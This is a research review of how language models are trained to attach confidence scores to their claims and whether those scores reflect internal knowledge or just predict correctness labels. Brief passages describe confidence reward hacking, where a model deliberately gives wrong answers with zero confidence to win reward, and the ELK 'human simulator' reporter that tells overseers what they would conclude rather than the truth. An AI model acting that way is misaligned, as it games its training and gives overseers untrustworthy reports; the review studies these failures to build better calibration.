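# Do Trained Confidence Scores Report a Model's Internal State or Predict Correctness Labels?

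## How a model is trained to score its own claims

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. The output is equally fluent whether or not it is true. One remedy is a confidence score, a number or word that the model attaches to a claim to indicate how likely the claim is to be correct. Readers can use the score to decide what to double-check. Software can use it to withhold a doubtful answer or hand the question to a human expert, two uses that Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) list in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*.

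Most models will give a confidence score when asked, but usually not a good one. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per question from three openly available models. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a score below 0.5, and wrong answers mostly got high scores, as right ones did. Developers therefore collect the model's past answers, mark each one right or wrong, and train the model until its scores fit the marks. Researchers have not settled what these trained scores measure.

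### From an answer to a correctness label

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) includes the example question "Who was the third president of the United States?" If a model answers "James Monroe", a grader compares this with the reference answer, Thomas Jefferson, and records a correctness label of 0. The label for "Thomas Jefferson" would be 1. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same model may give both answers on different tries. The label therefore applies to a particular answer rather than to the question.

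For short trivia answers, the grader can be a simple text comparison. Free-form answers typically need a second language model to judge whether the answer matches the reference. Long answers contain many claims, some right and some wrong. In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave a fact-checking model supporting evidence, had it rate every sentence of a long answer, and trained the answering model to append a score to each sentence. Any mistakes the grader makes go into the labels, and the model learns to fit its scores to those too.

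Training then uses thousands of labelled answers. For "James Monroe", it changes the model's internal settings so that the score is lower next time. The label records only that the answer was wrong, not why the model produced that name or what went on inside the model when it did. Training therefore favours any computation that predicts the label, whatever information it uses.

### What a score could draw on

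A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a series of processing stages called layers. At every layer, the model computes a long list of numbers for each token, called the activation or hidden state. Activations encode the information the model has computed about the text so far, but people cannot read that information directly. The model uses the final layer's activation to compute a probability for every token that could come next.

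Those probabilities already offer a crude confidence measure. A token's log-probability is the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and an answer's log-probability is the sum over its tokens. If the model gives "Thomas" a probability of 0.5 and then "Jefferson" 0.9, the whole answer has probability 0.45 and a log-probability of about −0.8. But this number depends on wording as well as on fact. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) explain in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* that the probability is split among all the ways of phrasing the same answer, and that extra tokens lower it even when they add nothing of substance.

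Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input, without changing the model itself. They record the activations at the end of many answers, pair them with the correctness labels, and train the probe to predict the labels. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that predicts correctness, but not that the model uses this information when it writes a score.

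### Three score formats

Verbalized confidence is a score written out as text: "Confidence: 80%". It needs no access to the model's internals, and anyone can read it.

The format that Kadavath and colleagues call P(True) shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is true or false. The score comes from the probabilities of the two replies, not from generated text. If "True" gets 0.6 and "False" gets 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Kadavath and colleagues obtained usable scores by including some worked examples in the prompt. Kapoor and colleagues trained the reply on graded answers and found that about a thousand were enough to beat the untrained methods. P(True) is basically a question about the world, because the model judges whether a proposed answer is right and normally has no explicit way of telling its own answer from one that somebody else typed in.

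P(IK), short for "probability that I know", is computed from the question alone, before the model answers. Kadavath and colleagues added an output head, a small component that turns the activation at the last token of the question into a single number. To get training labels, they sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, they put 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" in the training set. They then trained the head and the whole model together, so the activations could change to suit the task, whereas training a probe leaves the activations fixed.

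P(IK) also differs in estimating the chance that the model will get the question right, which Yang and colleagues separate from the chance that a particular answer is correct. If a model gives the correct answer, "Thomas Jefferson," on 20 of 30 tries and "James Monroe" on the other 10, the ideal P(IK) is 0.67, while the ideal score for the answer "James Monroe" is 0.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Before Answering*, combine two of these formats by training a model to write its confidence as text before it answers. They recompute the model's success rate on each question throughout training because, they argue, labels fixed in advance tend to teach superficial patterns such as problem difficulty. That seems right, but it is less clear that updating the labels solves the problem, since hard questions will still have low success rates and difficulty will still predict them.

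### How to tell whether a score is any good

A score is calibrated when stated confidence matches observed accuracy, so of 100 answers scored at 80%, 80 are correct. Three measures recur in the literature.

| Measure | What it computes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error (ECE); lower is better | Group answers by score, take the gap between average score and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size | 60 answers at 90% with 45 right (gap 0.15), 40 answers at 50% with 20 right (gap 0): ECE = 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 |
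| Brier score; lower is better | The average squared difference between score and label | A score of 0.9 on one right and one wrong answer: (0.01 + 0.81) / 2 = 0.41 |
| AUROC; higher is better, 0.5 is chance | The chance that a random correct answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one | Right answers at 0.9 and 0.6, wrong ones at 0.8 and 0.3: three of the four pairs are in order, so 0.75 |

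A model can have a perfect ECE and an AUROC no better than chance. For example, a model that gets 60% of its questions right and attaches "60%" to every answer has an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its score doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Less extreme cases occur in practice. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a probe with the verbalized confidence of a model that forecasts events. The two ranked right answers above wrong ones almost equally well, with AUROCs of about 0.76. But the probe's ECE was 0.044 and the verbalized score's was 0.093, because the model's high scores were too high. Forecasts it scored at 0.93 came true 70% of the time. Adjusting the scores can fix this kind of error without adding any information about which answers are wrong.

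### Supervised training on graded answers

In supervised training the developer fixes a set of graded answers and adjusts the model to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the labels. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, give a compact example. Their prompt asks the model for a short answer followed by a confidence from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, grades the answer. At the point where the model is about to write the number, ConfTuner reads the probability it gives to each of the 101 possible values, and computes

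loss = Σ qᵢ (y − i/100)²

where qᵢ is the probability of writing the value i, and y is the correctness label. This is a Brier score averaged over all the numbers the model might have written. Suppose the answer is wrong, and the model puts 70% of its probability on "90" and 30% on "20". The loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.04, or about 0.58. With all the probability on "20" it would be 0.04.

The squared error pushes the model toward the right confidence without anyone specifying what it is. If answers of some kind are correct with probability η and the model always writes p for them, its average loss is η(1 − p)² + (1 − η)p², which simplifies to η − 2ηp + p². This is smallest at p = η, so if two thirds of such answers are right, the model minimizes its loss by writing 67%. A loss with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Which answers count as the same kind depends on which differences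 between answers the model has learned to detect.

Training took about four minutes of computing. It used one answer to each of 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that need several steps of reasoning. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, ECE on fresh HotpotQA questions fell from 0.48 to 0.04, while AUROC rose only from 0.69 to 0.74. Most of the gain came from lowering inflated scores to a realistic level, and a smaller part from better separating right answers from wrong ones. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, ECE fell much less, from 0.63 to 0.42.

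Li and colleagues ran two side experiments that bear on where the score comes from. In the first, they left the Llama model unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on its last activation. On HotpotQA this did nearly as well as training the whole model, with an AUROC of 0.736 against 0.738. The activation evidently held much of the information a good score needs before any confidence training. But it also encodes the question's topic and wording, and the comparison doesn't show which information the classifier used. In the second experiment, they had the trained model give its confidence before its answer. AUROC dropped to 0.726 on HotpotQA, and from 0.67 to 0.64 on average over five datasets. They take this as a sign that the activations over the answer carry information about its correctness, which may be right, though the drop on HotpotQA is very small.

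### Reinforcement learning with a scoring-rule reward

In reinforcement learning there is no fixed set of answers. The model writes an answer and a score, a program grades the answer and computes a reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. A common procedure samples several responses to the same question and reinforces the ones that beat the group's average. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the reward

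R = z − (c − z)²

where z is the correctness label and c the confidence score. A right answer at 0.9 earns 0.99 and a right answer at 0.3 earns 0.51. A wrong answer at 0.3 costs 0.09, and at 0.9 it costs 0.81.

The separate z at the front keeps the model from gaining by giving wrong answers on purpose. Without it, a model with an even chance of answering a question correctly can expect a reward of at most −0.25 for trying, but it can get the maximum reward of 0 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and attaching a confidence of 0. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking and show that it can happen on ordinary datasets. With the z, an answer that is right with probability p earns p² on average when the confidence is also p, so the expected reward rises as the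 answers become more accurate.

There are several variants. Zhang and colleagues use a logarithmic reward, which punishes confident errors more severely than the Brier score does. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier term but uses a confidence score for the reasoning process as well as one for the answer. Some reinforcement learning methods train a second network, the critic, to predict the reward. When the reward is correctness, the critic's prediction can serve as a confidence score. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also tested this alternative to a written score in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* and found it a strong baseline.

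Reinforcement learning can only reward scores the model produces, so a model that almost never writes "30%" gets almost no feedback on that score. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the reward above, ECE fell but AUROC did not improve, because the model was mostly shifting between a few values it used often. They therefore add a round of supervised training beforehand, in which the target score is the average of the answer's label (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the model's success rate on the question. If the model gets a question right 40% of the time, a right answer has a target of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.2. The success rate makes up half of the target and is the same for every answer to the question, so a model could partly match these targets by learning which questions are hard.

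A model trained to score its own claims may learn to base the score on something in its activations that varies with whether it has the particular fact, or on features of the question that happened to go with right answers in the training data. A score based on features of the question can fail as soon as the questions change, while looking the same as before. Someone who relies on the score where no labels exist has no way to detect the failure.

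## The two readings, and why good calibration fits both

Suppose a trained model correctly dates the Treaty of Kanagawa to 1854 and gives the answer 30% confidence. On the self-report reading, the score is low because the model is internally uncertain about this date. On the label-prediction reading, the score is low because most of the model's treaty answers in training were wrong, and it would have given about 30% even for a treaty date it was certain of.

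To separate the two readings, we should ask which information in the model's activations the score depends on. Asking only whether the score uses the model's internal state doesn't separate them, because a language model computes everything it writes from its activations, which encode the topic of the question among other things. Even a score that depended only on the word "treaty" in the question would still pass through every layer.

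### Public and private information

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, and Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, divide that information in nearly the same way. The public part is whatever any capable reader could recover from the text, such as the topic, the type of question and how obscure the names in it are. The private part is specific to this model, for instance whether it managed to retrieve the date from memory. Ashuach and colleagues write

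h ≈ z_public ⊕ z_private

where h is the activation and ⊕ stands for combining the two parts. They count as private only those states that help predict whether the answer will be correct.

The division is conceptual. Researchers can't separate the two parts by inspecting an activation. They can only estimate them indirectly, for example by measuring how well the question alone predicts the label. The parts overlap in what they predict, because a model is also less likely to have memorized facts about obscure names. Still, the division makes it possible to state each reading exactly.

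On the label-prediction reading, the score depends only on the public part, so the same text gets the same score whether or not the model has learned the fact.

On the self-report reading, the score depends on the part of the model's internal state that isn't visible in the text. For the same text, the score rises as the model's hold on the fact gets firmer and falls as it weakens.

Trained scores probably draw on both parts, so the realistic aim is to find out how much each contributes. The self-report reading does not imply that the model is aware.

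Probe results alone don't establish the self-report reading. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compares a probe with the verbalized score on the same outputs, and the probe did better on every measure. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, one model's verbalized score had an ECE of 0.66. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites a similar mismatch in small models, where probes reached AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on items for which the verbalized score was near chance. It calls this a readout failure, meaning that the signal exists but doesn't reach the written score. These scores were prompted, and confidence training might well connect them to the signal. But the signal that the probes found may come from public cues. The probe in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* learned from one trivia dataset and stayed calibrated on three others, which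 suggests that it didn't rely on cues peculiar to that dataset. However, a public cue such as the obscurity of a name would carry over just as well.

### Answer checking

A third possibility fits neither reading. The model may judge its written answer afresh, as it would judge anyone else's. If the answer dates the Treaty of Kanagawa to 1754, any model that knows American warships reached Japan in the 1850s can give that answer a low score. This takes knowledge of the world, which a topic-based forecast does not. But the score gives the user no special information about the state that produced the answer, since another capable model shown the same question and answer should give about the same score.

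Seo and colleagues try to exclude answer checking by studying only predictions made before the answer exists. They argue that once the model can see the answer, the task may become more like reading comprehension. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares prompted confidence before and after solving. On mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6's AUROC was 0.50 before solving and 0.79 after. The gains for factual recall were modest. Answer checking would explain this pattern, because a written solution gives the model something to check. A self-report would also explain it if the relevant state only arises while the model is solving the problem.

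*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) favours a separate evaluation of how well question and answer fit together, at least for prompted scores. But that evaluation is not always independent of who gave the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares models' confidence in an answer presented as their own with their confidence in the same answer presented as the user's. For one cluster of wrong answers, confidence was close to 0 when the answer was presented as the user's and as high as 60% when it was presented as the model's. A score based only on checking the answer would not change in this way. The change isn't self-report either. It made the scores worse, and the conversation shows who wrote the answer, so a score can depend on authorship without containing any information about what the author knew.

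### Hard cases

If a model bases its confidence score only on having learned "I am weak on treaties", it is predicting labels, because the score is the same for every treaty question, whether or not the model knows the date at hand. An outsider with a record of the model's past results could produce the same score. In everyday speech, what the model has learned would still count as self-knowledge, since it is true and about the model, and another model might be strong on treaties. Seo and colleagues call this kind of prediction a domain shortcut and give the example of a model that is strong in science and weak in history. A predictor can do well on such a model just by recognizing history questions.

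A model could silently solve the problem again when it gets to the score, and write a high number if the two results match. The score would then depend on the model's ability to check an answer, but it wouldn't be private, because another model of similar ability could do the same check. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, exclude this case by definition, since they look for a model-specific capacity to assess one's own capabilities on a particular item "without exercising those capabilities".

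The exclusion mattered in a study by Moran and Whiting, who asked 20 models to say yes or no to whether they could solve each item. They then tested whether the more confident of two models also did better. In mathematics it seemed to, but only when a reasoning model was paired with an ordinary one. Reasoning models write out their working before they reply, and these models used that space to try the problem before stating their confidence.

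The line between answer checking and self-report is harder to draw for simple facts. Rechecking who the third president was means retrieving the name again, and how readily it comes back is the kind of state the self-report reading refers to. A score is answer checking if it depends on whether the two retrieved names agree, and self-report if it depends on the strength of the retrieval, but in practice agreement and strength will often be correlated.

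The remaining case is a model whose doubt appears in its visible reasoning. The models that Damani and colleagues trained write an analysis of their uncertainty before they give a number. If a model writes there that two dates seem equally plausible, any reader could infer a score of 50% from the text. The question is then why the model expressed doubt. It may have had two competing candidate dates, or it may have learned to hedge on questions about treaties. Models also don't use all the information in their written reasoning when they judge their confidence. Moran and Whiting fitted a simple statistical classifier to surface features of the reasoning that models produced while making these judgments. On three of six benchmarks, the classifier did better than the median model's own judgments.

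### What a proper scoring rule rewards

A proper scoring rule rewards a model for stating the probability that its answer is correct. But as Damani and colleagues point out, once the model has written its answer, the objective probability that it is correct is either 0 or 1, so a value such as 0.3 makes sense only relative to limited information.

Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, prove the general result. Fix the information F that a forecaster may use. Under any strictly proper scoring rule, the forecast with the best average score is the probability of the outcome given exactly that information. For a confidence score this is

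s = P(y = 1 | F)

where y is the correctness label. If F is only the topic, the best available score is the model's accuracy on the topic. That score is also perfectly calibrated, since 30% of the answers scored at 0.3 are right by construction.

Holzmann and Eulert also show that additional information never makes the best forecast worse on average. It makes the forecast strictly better unless the outcome is independent of the new information, given what the forecaster already knew. This is the best theoretical argument for the self-report reading. If the private part helps predict errors better than the text alone allows, a model that uses it can reach a lower loss, and training favours a lower loss.

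The theorem concerns ideal forecasts, though, and training may stop well short of them. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes a similar problem with human experts. All proper scoring rules reward experts equally for reporting what they believe, but some reward the effort of learning more beforehand more strongly than others. A model in training doesn't choose how much effort to make in that sense, but a topic is plausibly much easier for it to learn to detect than the state of a single memory, and may account for most of the available improvement.

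A more basic limit is that the loss depends only on the scores and the labels. If some public cue picks out the same answers as the private state, a scorer using the cue and one using the state will output the same numbers and have the same loss on every example. No amount of training data in which the cue and the state match can favour one scorer over the other.

Training on correctness labels can even reward a model for reporting a score that departs from its internal state. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) proposes a different target, faithful uncertainty, under which "I am confident" means that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. Suppose a model firmly associates a treaty with the wrong year and gives that year every time. A faithful score would be high, but the score that minimizes the Brier loss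 would be low if the topic or anything else about the question indicates that such answers are usually wrong.

### Film questions and treaty questions

Good calibration reveals little about how a scorer produces its scores. In an invented example, a model answers 500 questions about films and gets 90% right, then 500 about treaties and gets 30% right. Scorer A recognizes only the topic and outputs 0.9 for films and 0.3 for treaties. Scorer B also distinguishes between answers within each topic, yet both scorers can be well calibrated.

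| Answers | Number | Right | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, first group | 400 | 390 | 0.9 | 0.975 |
| Films, second group | 100 | 60 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Treaties, first group | 100 | 90 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Treaties, second group | 400 | 60 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

Both scorers are perfectly calibrated, because each score equals the accuracy of the answers that receive it. Scorer A's Brier score is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 on films and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on treaties, for an average of 0.15.

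Scorer A also has a respectable AUROC. With 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones, there are 240,000 pairs to rank. In 157,500 of them, a right film answer correctly scores above a wrong treaty answer. In another 75,000, both answers are on the same topic, so they tie and each pair counts as half. The last 7,500 pairs, a right treaty answer against a wrong film answer, are ranked in the wrong order. The AUROC is therefore (157,500 + 37,500) / 240,000, or about 0.81. According to Yona and colleagues, published AUROCs for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. The gap between the two topics is unusually large here, but Scorer A falls within that range even though it can only tell films from treaties.

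| Measure | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.15 | 0.094 |
| AUROC, all answers | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| AUROC within films | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| AUROC within treaties | 0.5 | 0.79 |

The difference is clear within a topic. Scorer A gives all film answers the same score, so it cannot pick out the 50 that are wrong. An AUROC well above 0.5 within films rules out a scorer that uses only the topic, which overall calibration can never do. B has the better Brier score, but a constant score of 0.6 would have a Brier score of 0.24, and recognizing the topic alone achieves more than 60% of B's improvement over that baseline.

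Scorer B's success doesn't prove self-report, however. B might give 0.9 to treaty answers that the model firmly remembers and 0.15 to the rest, or it might give 0.9 to answers about famous treaties and 0.15 to answers about obscure ones. If both rules pick out the same answers, every number in both tables stays the same. Fame is a realistic worry, because *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) sorted questions by the popularity of the people or things they concerned and found that the groups behaved quite differently. The "grouping loss" in its title is the extra loss from giving one score to answers whose true chances of being correct differ. For Scorer A, compared with B, it is 0.15 − 0.094 = 0.056.

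Scorer A resembles a "climatological" weather forecaster, who issues the same long-run distribution every day, whatever the current conditions, except that Scorer A has two such distributions instead of one. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) simulated 10,000 forecasts and found that a standard calibration check could not distinguish the climatological forecaster from an ideal one who knew the state of the atmosphere. The paper therefore recommends making forecasts as sharp, or concentrated, as possible while keeping them calibrated.

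*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that studies that omit calibration don't show whether a model knows when it is wrong. The paper compares two models that are both right 90% of the time, only one of which flags its errors with its confidence scores. That model is more useful, but the other would also be calibrated if it always gave a score of 90%, even though a constant score can't flag errors. Calibration still matters in practice, because overconfident errors do harm wherever the score comes from.

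Calibration also depends on which questions are in the test. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, show that a score can be calibrated on a benchmark as a whole but arbitrarily miscalibrated on parts of it. On the 100 treaty questions in the first group, Scorer A outputs 0.3 although 90% of the answers are right.

### Comparing answers to the same question

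The strictest within-topic comparison is between answers to a single question, and it is the only one where recognizing the question doesn't help. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, sampled 30 responses per question and measured how often the right answer in a right-wrong pair had the higher score. They tested four prompted methods on nine models, mostly with reasoning problems. Asking the model to rate its answer as 0 or 1 gave the lowest calibration error after rescaling, 0.005, but did worst on this comparison, with the right answer scoring higher in only 52% of pairs. P(True) had a calibration error of 0.030, and the right answer scored higher in 62% of pairs.

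Similar breakdowns for trained scores are rare, but *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) provides one. With calibration training, the correlation between a model's average confidence on a question and its success rate on that question rose from 0.31 to 0.56, while the typical spread of its scores across attempts at the same question fell by half, from 0.12 to 0.06. We would see both changes whether the scores were forecasts from cues in the question or reports of whether the model knows the fact, since neither the cues nor the model's knowledge changes between attempts.

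Comparing confidence scores for answers to the same question removes every cue in the question, but the scores could still depend on cues in the answer, such as its length, or on checking the answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) illustrates how much the question can contribute. Early in a model's reasoning, probes on hidden states added little to predictions across different questions once question difficulty was taken into account, but they could still separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

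Checking the written answer might alone produce most of a trained score's performance on familiar questions. Damani and colleagues trained a separate classifier, starting from the same base model, that read only a question and a written solution. On questions like those in training, it had an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66, while the confidence their main model learned to write for its own answers had an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69. The difference is small, and with an AUROC near 0.7, both miss many errors.

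### How people judge their own memory

Psychologists have faced much the same problem with people. In a typical experiment, participants study pairs of words and estimate after each pair how likely they are to recall the second word when shown the first. Their estimates are moderately accurate, and Koriat (1997), in *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study*, contrasts two explanations. On the direct-access view, people detect the strength of the memory directly. On the cue-utilization view, which Koriat defends, they infer their chances of recall from cues, and they are accurate only as long as those cues predict later recall. A later paper, *Mending metacognitive illusions in JOLs*, uses the term "metacognitive illusions" for the errors people make when they rely on invalid cues or overlook valid ones.

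Some of these cues are public, such as how closely related the two words are. That probably explains why, in earlier studies Koriat cites, one person's estimates moderately predicted another person's recall. Koriat calls other cues mnemonic, such as how easily the second word comes to mind. A mnemonic cue is specific to one person and varies with what that person has learned, but it is still only evidence about the memory. A confidence score based on something like ease of retrieval would count as self-report under the definition above, which doesn't require direct access to anything.

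In one condition of Koriat's first experiment, 16 students studied the same 50 word pairs twice. Recall rose by 30 percentage points on the second round, but estimated recall rose by only 16. Koriat argues that if the students had based their estimates directly on memory strength, estimated and actual recall should have risen together. Their underconfidence grew from about 5 points to 18, so calibration got worse. But their estimates better separated the pairs they would recall from those they would forget, with the correlation rising from 0.58 to 0.67. The estimates also depended less on how hard the pairs looked.

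Koriat interprets this as a shift from judging the material to using mnemonic cues. The evidence is indirect, because students given a new list in the second round improved nearly as much at separating the pairs, even though they still relied on apparent difficulty. But if Koriat is right, the estimates became more personal as their calibration got worse.

### Translating knowledge or predicting the grader

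*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a general version of the problem. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. Under some plans, a thief would steal the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still showed the diamond. To predict that image correctly, the system must represent the tampering somewhere. Its developers therefore train an additional component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using cases simple enough for people to label with confidence.

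Training could produce two different reporters. A direct translator puts what the system has inferred about the diamond into human terms, while a human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video. People reach the right conclusion in the training cases, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss there. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person.

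If a correctness grader replaces the human labeler, the direct translator corresponds to self-report and the human simulator to label prediction. The parallel is imperfect because a human simulator is wrong in exactly the cases the developers care about, while a forecast of correctness labels is useful as long as its cues still predict the labels. Christiano and colleagues also note that errors in the labels favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them, and this point applies directly to confidence training.

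The labels used in confidence training contain such errors. Seo and colleagues describe question sets with incomplete reference answers, such as one that lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field. A model that answers "mathematics" is also right, but its answer is labeled 0. On this example, an accurate report of what the model knows would score worse than a forecast that had learned which kinds of question have incomplete answer keys.

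Rewarding reporters whose answers change with the system's internal state would not necessarily fix this, even though a human simulator ignores most of that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a reporter uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations that a person would consider possible. Its answers vary with the state without reporting it. A confidence score could likewise change whenever the activations change and still carry no information about what the model knows, so the definition of self-report has to specify the direction in which the score moves.

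## How much the question alone gives away

If a trained confidence score only predicts correctness labels, it contains nothing that an outsider couldn't work out from the text. The simplest way researchers test this is to train a classifier on the same questions and correctness labels, without access to the model's activations, and measure how well it predicts which answers are wrong. If the classifier reaches an AUROC of 0.80, a confidence score that also reaches 0.80 may contain no information about the model's state.

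### Subtracting what the question predicts

Seo and colleagues call their version of this test the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE). They ran it on probes, not on written scores. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, answer factual questions, and graded the answers. They then trained a probe, here a three-layer network, to predict the grade from the model's hidden state at the point where the answer begins. For comparison, they gave the question and nothing else to sBERT, a language model with only 22.7 million parameters that turns a sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers summarizing its meaning. Another network of the same design learned to predict Llama's grades from that embedding, and its AUROC is the AQE. They subtract it from the probe's AUROC:

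A(M) ≈ A(Q, M) − A(Q)

Here A is the AUROC, Q is information about the question, and M is information about the model. They equate using M with self-awareness. They take the probe's AUROC as A(Q, M), because the hidden state contains both kinds of information, and use the AQE as a proxy for A(Q).

The stand-in works only if sBERT picks up the same cues from the question as Llama does, but has too little world knowledge for that knowledge to help. A model that small surely has little world knowledge, but it is less clear that it picks up every cue. For instance, it may not detect that a name is obscure, and the effect of obscure names would then remain after the subtraction and be counted as Llama's self-awareness.

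The formula also assumes that the two contributions add up, which can't be true of AUROCs because an uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, not 0. A(M) is therefore only the increase from adding the model's information to the question's, and it can look small even when the model's information is valuable. In the invented example of film and treaty questions, Scorer A used only the topic and had an AUROC of 0.81, while Scorer B had 0.92. By subtraction, B's extra information adds only 0.11, although B ranks answers within a topic with an AUROC of about 0.8 and A can't rank them at all.

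### Incomplete answer keys, domain and question type

Seo and colleagues describe three main "shortcuts", or cues in the question that reveal the label. One comes from incomplete answer keys, as in the Daniel Bernoulli example. Some dataset creators avoid this problem by adding details to a question until only one answer fits.

Another shortcut is to recognize the question's domain. In ParaRel, a set of simple facts from 31 domains, Llama's accuracy within a domain tends to be either very high or very low, so the domain is usually enough to predict whether its answer is correct.

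Question type also matters, because guessing gets half of yes/no questions right and almost no open ones. In Mintaka, a set of trivia questions, Llama correctly answered 73% of the yes/no questions but only 40% of those that asked for a number. Whether a question's answer changes over time can also serve as a shortcut, and Seo and colleagues expect that other shortcuts remain undiscovered. They designed the AQE to capture the total effect without a list of cues.

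Across six datasets, the question alone predicted Llama's errors with an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.83. The test was repeated on four of the datasets after removing question types that give away the label, using different domains for training and testing, or both.

| Dataset | Version | Question alone (AQE) | Probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | Original | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| ParaRel | New domains in the test | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
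| Mintaka | Original | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| Mintaka | Fewer question types, new domains | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| HotpotQA | Original | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| HotpotQA | No yes/no or either-or questions | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Explain | Original | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Explain | New domains in the test | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.07 |

The differences come from the unrounded AUROCs. (Seo and colleagues also give 0.68 for the question alone on the original HotpotQA, which would make that difference 0.12, and their printed difference for the original Mintaka, 0.09, doesn't match their own AUROCs.)

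On the original ParaRel the probe looks excellent, but the question alone is enough to achieve most of its performance. On new domains, the AUROCs of the probe and the question-only baseline both fall, and the difference between them doubles. Seo and colleagues conclude that information about the model matters more once the shortcuts are gone. Part of the change is probably arithmetic, since an AUROC can't exceed 1 and a baseline of 0.83 leaves little room above it.

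Explain, where the task is to describe a person, book or event, shows the opposite pattern. Its difference fell by more than half when the domains changed. The original difference of 0.15 was the largest of the four and had seemed the best evidence of self-awareness. Much of the original difference probably came from domain cues that sBERT had missed, or from a signal that the model encodes differently in each domain.

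The probe's advantage over the question alone also depends on the measure. On the restricted HotpotQA, it was 0.18 in AUROC but only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy. About 71% of Llama's answers there were wrong, so a classifier that nearly always predicts "wrong" is hard to beat on accuracy.

Seo and colleagues propose relying more on token probabilities. They tell the model to answer in one word and average the probabilities of the top candidates for the first token. On ParaRel's new domains, this average had an AUROC of 0.73, better than the probe's 0.70. Scorer A's 0.9 for films and 0.3 for treaties show that a single number can depend entirely on the topic, although Seo and colleagues consider their average nearly free of information about the question because it is only one number. A written confidence score is also a single number, so it needs a question-only baseline just as much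 as a probe does.

### Stronger and weaker outsiders

The model's internal state seems to add more when the question-only predictor it is compared with is weaker. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, compared probes of the model's activations with TF-IDF, which uses only the words in a text and how distinctive they are. For one small mathematics model, the probe predicted success with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.64 for TF-IDF. On programming problems, TF-IDF reached 0.86 and the best probe 0.91. Words are a poor guide to how hard a mathematics problem is, so the wide gap in mathematics may show only that the probe is better at detecting difficulty. The activations do encode difficulty. On competition problems, linear probes recovered how hard people find a problem with a rank correlation of at least 0.83, but the model's own success rate with at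 most 0.64.

A model's hidden states add less to predictions of correctness when the baseline is stronger. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, accounting for question difficulty cut the hidden states' contribution to AUROC from 0.15 to about 0.05. The probe could still tell right from wrong answers to the same question, but a TF-IDF classifier did so equally well from the same opening words of the model's reasoning, so that information was also in the text.

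*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over the best prompt-based baseline. Hidden states were more useful for predicting whether the model would refuse a question or make up an answer, where they beat text features by 7 points. This makes sense because the activations determine whether the model refuses, whereas correctness also depends on the facts.

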